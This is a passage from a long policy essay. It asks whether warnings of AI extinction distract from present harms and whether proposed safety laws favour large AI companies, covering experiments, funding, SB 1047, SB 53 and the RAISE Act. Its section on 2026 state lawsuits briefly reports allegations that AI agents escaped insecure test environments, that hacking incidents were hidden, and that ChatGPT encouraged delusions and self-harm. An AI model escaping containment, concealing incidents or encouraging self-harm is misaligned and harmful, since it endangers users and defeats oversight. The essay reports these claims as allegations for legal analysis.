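They agreed that investment had risen. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion. But they thought the success of ChatGPT explained this better than warnings of doom did. They also agreed that AI executives are prominent, but attributed this to the executives' existing wealth and power. Tobacco and energy executives have dominated policy debates while playing down the dangers of their products.

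Swoboda and colleagues also doubted that companies deliberately use talk of extinction to divert attention, because frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation. They pointed out that OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator in 2024 about agreements that stopped employees from reporting safety risks. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a company could benefit from general talk about AI's immense power and still want to hide a specific failed safety test.

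They concluded that the distraction argument was "largely unsupported" but accepted that some distraction was possible. For example, a regulator worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless. Their reconstruction of the argument also requires critics to prove more than Calo needs to. He needs to show only that some limited resource went to work on extinction and would otherwise have gone to present harms, not that talk of extinction caused the investment boom.

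### Public concern

Attention to extinction might draw several limited resources away from present harms, and each requires different evidence. It might reduce public concern about those harms, which researchers can test with surveys. It might also take press coverage, which they can measure by counting articles; research money, which appears in grant records; or lawmakers' time, which appears in hearings and statutes. These can change separately, so voters may remain very worried about deepfakes while a legislative committee devotes its only AI hearing of the year to extinction.

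The best evidence is on public concern. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, and nobody took part twice.

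Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present dangers, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read no headlines. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times.

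Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each one was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Reading headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument holds for public concern, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for present harms.

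| Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (P below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (P = 0.56) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

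The P-values give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses at once. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Only the increase in the first study is below that threshold, and it is evidence against the distraction argument. The drop of 0.42 in the second study almost meets the threshold and is the only result that favours the critics. It did not recur in the third study, which had more participants.

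Participants in the third study also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and considered present harms more likely, regardless of which headlines they had read. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that fears about alarmist coverage may be exaggerated.

The experiments are limited evidence even about public concern. Five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news coverage, which the control group had also experienced. Participants also rated each danger separately, so, as in Martínez and Winter's survey on future generations, they could express more concern about one without expressing less about another.

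The experiments can't settle whether concern about extinction diverts grants or legislation from present harms. A person can worry more about extinction and just as much about bias, but a foundation can't give the same dollar to two organisations. Public opinion has some influence on politicians, so the experiments are indirectly relevant to lawmaking, but they did not measure how a committee chair or a grantmaker chooses between subjects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, took the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but left open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

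### Press coverage

News outlets have limited space, so one story can push out another. Hoes and Gilardi cite Roe and Perkins's research on British headlines as evidence that alarmist coverage of AI is often about existential themes. Coverage as a whole appears to deal more with concrete harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news articles with the academic papers behind the MIT Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI dangers, and found that the news articles concentrated more on tangible harms to society, such as economic and environmental damage, misuse and misinformation. Misuse by malicious people was the second most common type of risk in the news and the third most common in the papers.

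Coverage of extinction had evidently not taken over the news, but this comparison can't show whether it had displaced other stories. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same outlets from before the spring of 2023, when warnings of extinction became common, and see whether stories about present harms became rarer or coverage of AI simply grew.

An analysis posted on the effective altruism movement's online forum in 2023 compared Google searches before and after extinction became a major topic. Searches for prominent researchers on present harms, and for their organisations, mostly held steady or increased. The analysis's author worked in AI governance and reported being closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics.

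The author also built a statistical model to separate the effect of extinction talk from that of growing interest in AI generally. In the model, a large rise in searches about extinction was associated with a modest fall in searches about copyright and a modest rise in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The author called this weak evidence because the model probably omitted other influences on searches. Searches measure curiosity, which may have little to do with what newspapers print.

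### Research money

The forum analysis also covered grants. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. Its previous grant, in 2021, had been $570,000 over five years. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues relied on this analysis when they wrote that funding for AI ethics organisations had continued.

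The figures make a sudden collapse in funding very unlikely. But they cover only a few months, and foundations often plan grants long in advance, so they may have committed some of this money before the spring of 2023. Funding could also have grown faster if nobody had been talking about extinction.

Whether longtermist grants for legal research take away from work on present harms depends on what the donors would otherwise have funded. A longtermist donor who stopped funding legal work on AI catastrophe would probably turn to pandemics, another early concern of the Legal Priorities Project, before biased hiring software. If so, the known legal grants took little or nothing from research on present harms.

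The money may instead have come at the expense of the world's poor. Jecker and colleagues quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asked why anyone following effective altruism's reasoning would buy malaria nets "when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". They add that William MacAskill accepts that longtermism can mean moving resources from the global poor to preventing existential risk. This is a serious objection to longtermism, but it is separate from the charge of neglecting the victims of AI.

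Researchers may be harder to replace than grant money. Some of the researchers and aspiring law professors who take LawAI's fellowships might otherwise have studied privacy or discrimination. Law schools hire few specialists in technology, so a small programme could change what the next generation of professors writes about even if no foundation changed its grants. A researcher could test this by comparing the publications of LawAI's fellows with those of applicants it narrowly rejected.

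### Lawmaking time

The clearest sign that attention to extinction has displaced attention to present harms in government comes from the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. According to the forum analysis, three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction. The organisers said that other national and international bodies were already dealing with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues considered this division of labour reasonable and compared it to climate summits, which focus on global warming and leave habitat loss to others.

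Legislation, however, suggests that present harms still get attention. Swoboda and colleagues noted that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Part of this evidence is now out of date, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and California has since passed a law on frontier models.

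Officials have continued to address present harms, however. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes a federal inquiry into how chatbots affect children and a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors, both from the autumn of 2025. That November, 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws.

The fight over a moratorium on state AI laws is a problem for the distraction argument. The moratorium threatened laws on deepfakes and discrimination as well as laws on catastrophe, so LawAI's work on the Byrd Rule also helped people concerned with present harms, even though donors had built the organisation to prevent catastrophe.

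One example can't show how lawmakers divide their time overall. Researchers could count hearings, staff hours and enacted provisions on extinction and on present harms before and after the spring of 2023. But a rise in attention to extinction would support Calo only if the time came from present harms rather than from subjects unrelated to AI.

### Price's case for attending to both

Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought critics were applying the wrong standard to extinction. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he replied to the Nature editorial with the risk-management rule that the more damage a failure could do, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

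Price's main example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail in cold weather, but their managers overruled them. NASA's management was aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put the actual rate at about 1 in 100. Price argued that society should demand a much safer standard when eight billion lives are at stake. He suggested about 1 in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

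Price therefore placed the burden of proof on those who want to set extinction aside. He argued that they must be confident the risk is tiny, and he didn't think Nature's editors had the expertise to justify that confidence. He also objected to their suggestion that scientists who warned of extinction were performing "a magician's sleight of hand". He wrote that people who dislike a warning often attack the motives of whoever gives it.

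A familiar objection is that this rule would let anyone block anything by describing a terrible enough disaster. Price agreed that this was a problem in general, but replied that experts' probability estimates for an AI disaster were "very far from tiny".

His rule is more useful for deciding whether a danger deserves attention than for deciding how much it deserves. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. That is enough to justify some research, but many ordinary hazards kill more people every year. A 1% chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which would justify an enormous effort. A lawmaker choosing between two hearings needs to know which estimate is closer to the truth.

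Price also replied that regulators often don't need to choose between present harms and extinction risk. They have to deal with both, and decisions about today's systems can limit the options available later. He recognised that time and money are finite, but thought this was a reason to plan for both together and avoid wasteful specialisation. This works best when one measure serves both purposes, as a rule on testing or reporting accidents might. It does little for someone facing biased hiring software if the regulator tests only whether systems can help with biological weapons.

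### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Courts and prosecutors can act on present harms without new legislation. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they coordinated the cases and shared the same outside lawyers. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were harmful. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

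Florida had brought a similar case in June, as the Florida Attorney General announced in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. California's attorney general followed in November, as Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

More than three years of public argument about extinction did not prevent officials from applying ordinary consumer law to a chatbot. The October suits rely mainly on state laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan notes that some states added older claims such as negligence, public nuisance and defective design. States had already used similar theories against Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement over the effects of its social media platforms on teenagers.

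The attorneys general also treated the two kinds of danger as compatible. Idaho accused OpenAI of creating "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", as quoted in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Iowa brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Arizona alleges that OpenAI failed to secure its test environments and hid the resulting hacking incidents from consumers. Some states want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the models' alignment with human values can be demonstrated, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

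Part of the states' evidence also counts against Calo's prediction that warnings of catastrophe would lead to easier rules for developers. According to Bernard and Hendrix's summary, the complaints cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research as part of a "façade" of safety. If a court accepts that argument, a company that talks about grave dangers and promises to work on them will give prosecutors evidence to use against it.

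OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said it had found nothing close to the July incident in its review of misaligned models. The states still have to prove their allegations.

The suits cover only some of the harms on Calo's list. Arizona's claims concern false statements about safety, manipulative design, inadequate testing and age checks, unlicensed professional advice and escaped agents. None is about racial discrimination, lost jobs or energy use. Children's safety is popular with voters in both parties, and seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans who had a recent victory over Meta to build on. Harms with less political appeal could be losing attention even as these cases go ahead.

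The suits also can't show what would have happened if nobody had warned of extinction. The states might have sued OpenAI sooner, or also brought cases about biased hiring software. Or they might have sued later, because the July break-in gave them evidence and publicity that complaints about chatbots alone would have lacked.

Social media offers a rough comparison. Dozens of states sued Meta in 2023, thirteen years after Instagram's launch, though nobody had been warning that Instagram would cause human extinction. Florida sued OpenAI less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. Enforcement can therefore be slow for reasons other than talk of extinction, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of such talk, because the states learned from the Meta cases how to bring the later ones.

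## Do the proposed rules favour large AI companies?

Calo expected warnings of extinction to lead to easier rules for AI developers. Other critics worry about strict rules, because the largest companies can afford to comply and their rivals may not be able to. A law meant to restrain OpenAI or Google could therefore protect them from competition, whether or not it made anyone safer.

### How safety rules can protect large companies

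Many compliance costs are fixed, so a small company pays about as much as a large one. Suppose a law requires reports, legal advice and an audit that together cost $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion a year, but half for a start-up that brings in $10 million. *Law Proofing the Future*, by the law professor Gregory Dickinson, gives a recent example from Mississippi, which ordered social media platforms to verify their users' ages. Two small competitors of the major platforms were affected: Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply.

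Licensing is a further obstacle because it bars companies without a licence from competing. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, drew on that experience in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). The commission oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. Broadcasting licences were originally meant to serve public purposes such as competition and a diversity of voices, but the industry gradually got these purposes weakened or removed. Wheeler expected AI licences to enrich established companies in the same way.

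The comparison with radio is imperfect. Two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so a regulator has to turn some broadcasters away, but an AI regulator could license every developer that passed a test. Wheeler himself pointed out that AI models are not scarce. He thought this made licensing impractical as well as unfair, since people could run "pirate" AI on models they had downloaded for free.

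Regulators also depend on companies for information. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Dickinson thinks AI is especially vulnerable to this kind of capture. Governments struggle to hire specialists, and even a specialist may not know how a company adjusts its systems or weighs their risks. Officials therefore ask the companies, which can present their internal practices as the standard for everyone. A rival with a different design or less money may be unable to meet that standard.

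Regulatory capture can also make rules too weak. A company with influence over its regulator may care more about lenient inspections than about keeping rivals out. Anyone who fears an AI disaster has good reason to worry about this kind of capture.

### Wu's case against licensing

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked Congress for a new agency to license AI development "above a certain scale of capabilities", and Microsoft's president soon supported the idea. Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who had helped design President Biden's competition policy, rejected it in a Washington Post interview. "Licensing regimes are the death of competition in most places they operate," he said. He also opposed a new federal agency for AI, which he feared would "freeze the industry even before it gets started".

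That November, Wu developed the argument in a New York Times essay, which the Minnesota Star Tribune reprinted as *How much regulation of AI is too much?* (2023). He thought lawmakers who regulate speculative risks may choose the wrong target. In 1992, for example, Congress wrote detailed rules for digital audio tape, a format that the internet and MP3 files soon made irrelevant. Early rules also create barriers to entry, since established companies can pay for lawyers and experts that start-ups can't afford. Wu expected the strictest regulation to leave only companies such as Google, Microsoft and Apple, and their closest partners, in the market. He suggested it might be no coincidence that these companies were the strongest advocates of AI regulation.

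Wu quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction but did not mention the Legal Priorities Project, its donors or any legal scholar they had funded. He accepted part of their case, writing that the White House was "not wrong" to want standardised tests and independent oversight of catastrophic risk, but he objected to licences and heavy compliance costs. He wanted the government to make AI systems identify themselves, enforce the laws against fraud and deception, and pay for open-source models as a public alternative to large companies' models.

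Licensing also had supporters outside the industry. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for requiring government approval of frontier models, lists supporters including Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who proposed licences in a bipartisan framework.

### Dickinson's wider warning

Dickinson opposes most new statutes about particular technologies, including those that require no licence. His main example of capture is California's consumer privacy law of 2018. A wealthy property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, had threatened to put a privacy measure to the voters. Legislators hurried to pass their own bill first, relying partly on wording from lobbyists, who softened the bill. The state's assessment predicted that small companies would bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs. When California created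 an agency to enforce the law, large technology companies commented on its draft rules, funded white papers and hired former officials.

Dickinson grants that the law gave consumers real new rights and that everyone involved may have acted in good faith. Legislators consulted the industry because they were afraid of breaking something. He argues that they will always do this, so the choice is between the existing law and "whatever Google might wish the law to be".

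He would rather leave new technology to general law, such as negligence, contract and fraud, which courts can extend case by case. That puts him closer to Weil, who also relies on courts, than to Arbel, Tokson and Lin. But liability can favour large companies too. A start-up might find Weil's compulsory insurance much harder to afford than a duty to publish a safety report, since insurers would presumably charge more for a company with no record. A court award that Google could easily pay could also bankrupt a start-up.

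### Kaminski on rights and redress

Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, was less concerned with competition. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), she asked what people lose when lawmakers treat the harms of AI as risks to be managed. She examined the European Union's data protection law and draft AI Act, two American bills and a set of voluntary federal guidelines. None of these was proposed by longtermist-funded scholars.

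Risk regulation, as Kaminski described it, tries to measure possible harms across a whole population and reduce them before they happen. It usually assumes that people will use the technology, so officials look for ways to fix a system and seldom ask whether anyone should use it. Measurable harms such as car crashes get more attention than loss of dignity or privacy. Experts may also settle political questions, such as how much unfairness to allow in a hiring system, as if they were purely technical.

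Many of these rules give the people harmed no remedy. For example, a company that sells biased hiring software has to assess the bias and try to reduce it, but a rejected applicant has no right under the rules to challenge the decision or receive compensation. Regulation can also take away an existing right to sue. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked injured patients' claims under state law.

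Kaminski connected this loss of redress to regulatory capture. Lawsuits reveal new failures that regulators can learn from. Without lawsuits, regulators need another way to keep their rules current. Many scholars, including Kaminski, recommend revising the rules continually in consultation with the companies, but she acknowledged that this gives the industry more chances to shape the rules.

Kaminski's objection is weaker against rules meant to prevent catastrophes. She wrote that risk regulation is "arguably well suited" to taking precautions against them, though nobody can identify every danger in advance. Compensation also fails after a large enough disaster, as Weil argued. Kaminski even regretted that lawmakers made so little use of conditional licensing, under which a regulator can shut down a system whose owner breaks the terms of its licence. She and Wu, both technology-law scholars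 who worry about powerful companies, disagree about licences.

Her remaining objection is a warning about the rest of AI law. Rules against catastrophe could do a lot of damage to individual rights if legislators treated them as a substitute for the right to sue, though they do none if people keep that right.

### The 2023 proposal for licensing frontier models

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known academic proposal for licensing, which is also the easiest to accuse of serving the industry. Seven of the paper's 24 authors listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft among their affiliations, and three of the six main contributors worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

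Several authors are among the funded legal scholars, including Noam Kolt and two founders of the Legal Priorities Project, Jonas Schuett and Cullen O'Keefe (who worked at OpenAI at the time). Each author took part as an individual and did not necessarily agree with everything in the paper.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted to regulate highly capable general-purpose models that might have dangerous abilities, such as helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon. They suggested identifying these models by how much computation was used to train them, with a threshold of perhaps 10^26 operations. Developers would register with the government, assess their models for dangers, let outside experts test them and keep watching for problems after release. A regulator could punish companies that broke the rules.

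Licensing was the strictest option that Anderljung and colleagues discussed. Developers might need a licence to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to train one, because someone could steal the model before its release. Anderljung and colleagues compared this to the permission the United States requires for testing experimental aircraft. They thought licensing would be justified only for the most dangerous activities, where other rules were inadequate, and would probably be too burdensome for the models of 2023.

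They also raised Wu's objection themselves. They wrote that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that held licences, and that regulators who relied on industry expertise might favour the industry. They suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply, waiting periods before former regulators could work for the companies, and stronger action against abuse of market power. Another main contributor, Jess Whittlestone, was at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In a post on the paper, the centre said it expected some form of licensing to be necessary and warned that companies had "a clear conflict of interest" in setting the terms.

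These safeguards are sensible, but they depend on the government that the companies would be trying to influence. A subsidy can cover the cost of paperwork, but it does much less for a challenger that waits six months for a decision while licensed rivals sell and improve their models. Wu's argument is therefore strong against this part of the paper, but weaker against registration and reporting, which cost money but don't let an official keep a company out of the market.

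### California's SB 1047

The first serious legislative test was SB 1047, a California bill by Senator Scott Wiener. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed a draft in June 2024, after the state Senate passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1. The draft covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by retraining one of these with a very large amount of additional computation.

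Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2028, the developer would also have needed a certificate from an outside auditor.

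The committee insisted that this was not a licensing regime. Developers did not have to apply to the state before training or releasing a model, although the auditor's certificate would have worked somewhat like a licence. The draft also helped smaller companies by requiring developers who sold access to their models to publish uniform prices, and by having the state plan a public computing cluster. Fines rose with the size of the project, up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

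Funded legal scholars are harder to find here than in the 2023 paper. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, a critical newsletter post, called Dan Hendrycks, the computer scientist who directs the Center, "the intellectual force behind the bill".

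Law professors outside that circle criticised the bill's effect on small companies. Mark Lemley of Stanford, in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, said "the Googles of the world" could set up compliance systems much more easily than start-ups. Zac Henderson, a visiting assistant professor quoted in UC Law San Francisco's *Cal AI Safety Bill Expert Advisory* (2024), praised the bill's focus on a narrow class of harms but worried about the paperwork, particularly for small companies. Lemley did not mention LawAI or the field's donors.

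The spending threshold answers much of this criticism. A company that has spent $100 million on computing for one model can afford to write a safety plan. Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems. Lemley described the bill as covering "all AI projects" and gave the example of an AI that writes poetry, but the bill would have covered such a system only if it was also one of the most expensive models in the world. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) complained that opponents repeatedly misdescribed which developers the bill covered.

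The trade group Chamber of Progress argued in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that the bill favoured the largest companies because it regulated original frontier models more strictly than models derived from them. But a start-up is much more likely to adapt an existing model than to spend $100 million on a new one, so this difference would mostly have helped small companies.

Lemley's point about open models is more persuasive. Many start-ups build on models that large companies such as Meta publish for anyone to use. Developers might have stopped publishing models because they would have had to consider what other people might do with a model after changing it, even though the committee stressed that they would have to shut down only the copies they controlled. Start-ups could then have lost these free models and had to buy access from the few companies that sold it. A size threshold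 doesn't prevent this, because the harm to small firms comes from how large firms react.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 for nearly the opposite reason. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he warned that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Lowering the bill's threshold would cover more of these models, but more start-ups would have to pay for compliance.

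### Who fought the bill

Wu observed in 2023 that the largest companies were the strongest advocates of regulation, but by 2024 many of them were fighting it. Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Google, Meta, the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet also opposed it. But the industry was divided. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a number of technology companies supported an early version of the bill. Anthropic wrote in August 2024, after winning amendments, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, urged the state to pass it. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies also supported the bill.

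Most of the largest established companies tried to stop SB 1047, and they had lawyers and economists to work out whether it would help them. Their opposition is good evidence that the bill would not have benefited them overall. It is weaker evidence about the effect on small firms, because a rule can cost Google more than it gains from the rule's effect on competitors and still hurt those competitors more. OpenAI could also have opposed this bill while wanting a federal licence on terms it had helped to write.

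### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which mainly requires companies to disclose what they are doing about catastrophic risk. It drew on a report by an expert group that Newsom convened after his veto. Advocacy groups, including Encode and Economic Security California Action, were again sponsors. In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a requirement for annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed it before the final vote. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

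SB 53 applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, but most of its duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish basic information about new frontier models and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

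New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by the legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, began as a stricter bill. The version that passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after the sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee it.

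| | SB 1047 (June 2024 draft) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | $100 million in computing for one model | $500 million in annual revenue for most duties | $500 million in annual revenue for most duties |
| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
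| Highest fines | 10% of development cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. OpenAI did not endorse it and asked Newsom to treat companies that followed comparable federal or European rules as complying with California's. Industry trade groups opposed the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the amended RAISE Act while asking for a national law. Yet Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, announced a campaign to keep Bores out of Congress.

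Wu's objection has little force against these two laws. Neither requires a licence, and a company with $500 million in revenue can pay someone to write a safety plan. A new competitor could spend heavily on training and still have only the lighter duties until its revenue grew. The laws may even help new competitors a little, because they can learn what the leading companies do from the published safety plans.

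The other form of capture, in which companies weaken the rules that apply to them, is easier to see. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act dropped the ban on dangerous releases, the audits or most of the fines that were in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act. A $1 million fine is trivial for a company that earns billions. Companies had lobbied for weaker duties and got them, though some legislators may have been persuaded that the stricter versions were mistaken, as Newsom said he was.

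Kaminski's objection also applies more clearly to the later laws. The June draft of SB 1047 stated that its duties added to existing law, and it let courts award damages to injured people in some cases. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties for a company's failure to publish or report, and the money doesn't go to anyone the company has hurt. The law gives victims no new right to compensation, though they can still sue under ordinary tort law, and an incident report might help them prove their case.

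### Attempts to override state law

Large companies can also seek an advantage by asking governments to remove rules. In a March 2025 letter, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from the growing number of state AI bills. It also called the Chinese developer DeepSeek "state-controlled" and recommended a ban on its models, which Dickinson cites as an example of a dominant company promoting rules that suit it. Two years earlier, OpenAI had asked for licensing. A company that fears its competitors can ask for a licensing system, a national law that overrides state rules, or a ban on a particular rival, depending on what the current government is likely to grant.

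The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025, but the Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. LawAI and many campaigners against AI's present harms had opposed it. Supporters failed to attach a similar measure to that year's defence bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order instead. In it, he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override such laws by statute.

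Only Congress or a court, not an executive order, can set aside a state law, and states have continued to act. Hochul signed the RAISE Act after Trump's order, and the attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 relied on their own states' laws.

Supporters of a national override make the same argument about fixed costs that Wu made about licensing. They say a start-up can't keep up with fifty different sets of rules. Kevin Frazier, a LawAI research affiliate, and Adam Thierer made a similar argument in a May 2025 essay on the roughly 1,000 AI bills introduced that year, so people connected to LawAI don't all take the same side. The argument has some force against state laws on hiring software or chatbots, which can apply to small firms. It has much less force against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because few start-ups come near their thresholds. If Congress overrode only those two laws,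 the largest developers would benefit most.

### Motives and the 2026 antitrust suit

Some critics go further and claim that the companies talk about catastrophe to get rules that keep rivals out. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that many academics with no company ties share the companies' fears, and that some employees have given up large sums to leave and warn the public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was already discussing the danger of superintelligent AI in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed.

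Alexander's evidence makes it hard to believe that the industry invented the danger to sell regulation, but it doesn't show what a given rule would do. The economist Bruce Yandle described the problem in 1983 with the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more when the shops were shut. The Baptists' sincerity did not reduce the bootleggers' profits. Similarly, O'Keefe and his co-authors could have proposed licensing purely to prevent disasters and still have strengthened OpenAI. Conversely, a company might support a reporting rule for selfish reasons, and the rule might still give the public useful warnings without much harm to competition.

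On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what the law allows.

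If competitors agree to hold back their products, customers may get worse products or pay more, even when the competitors have a good reason. Subscribers who sue will have difficulty proving an agreement. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough by itself to show one. Several executives can favour a slowdown without agreeing to it together, because each has read the same evidence.

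Antitrust law also treats lobbying differently from private deals. Since a 1961 case about railways and truckers, the Supreme Court has generally protected companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. So four companies could be liable for privately agreeing to pause, but could lawfully ask Congress for a licensing system that kept everyone else out for years.

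## Are the premises too speculative to found law on?

A rule that costs start-ups money or keeps them out of a market is easier to defend if the danger it addresses is real. Calo, Wu and other critics call AI catastrophe speculative and want law to have a firmer basis. "Speculative" covers several doubts. One critic may think no AI system will ever be able to threaten humanity, while another may expect very powerful systems but doubt that legislators can do anything useful about them in advance.

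### Five premises

The case for a law to prevent AI from causing human extinction depends on five claims:

1. AI systems will gain dangerous capabilities, such as designing a virus or breaking into well-defended computer networks.
2. A system with these capabilities will act against its developers' instructions, or somebody will misuse it.
3. Safeguards will fail to prevent or contain the damage.
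4. The damage could be so great that nobody survives.
5. Law can make this outcome less likely.

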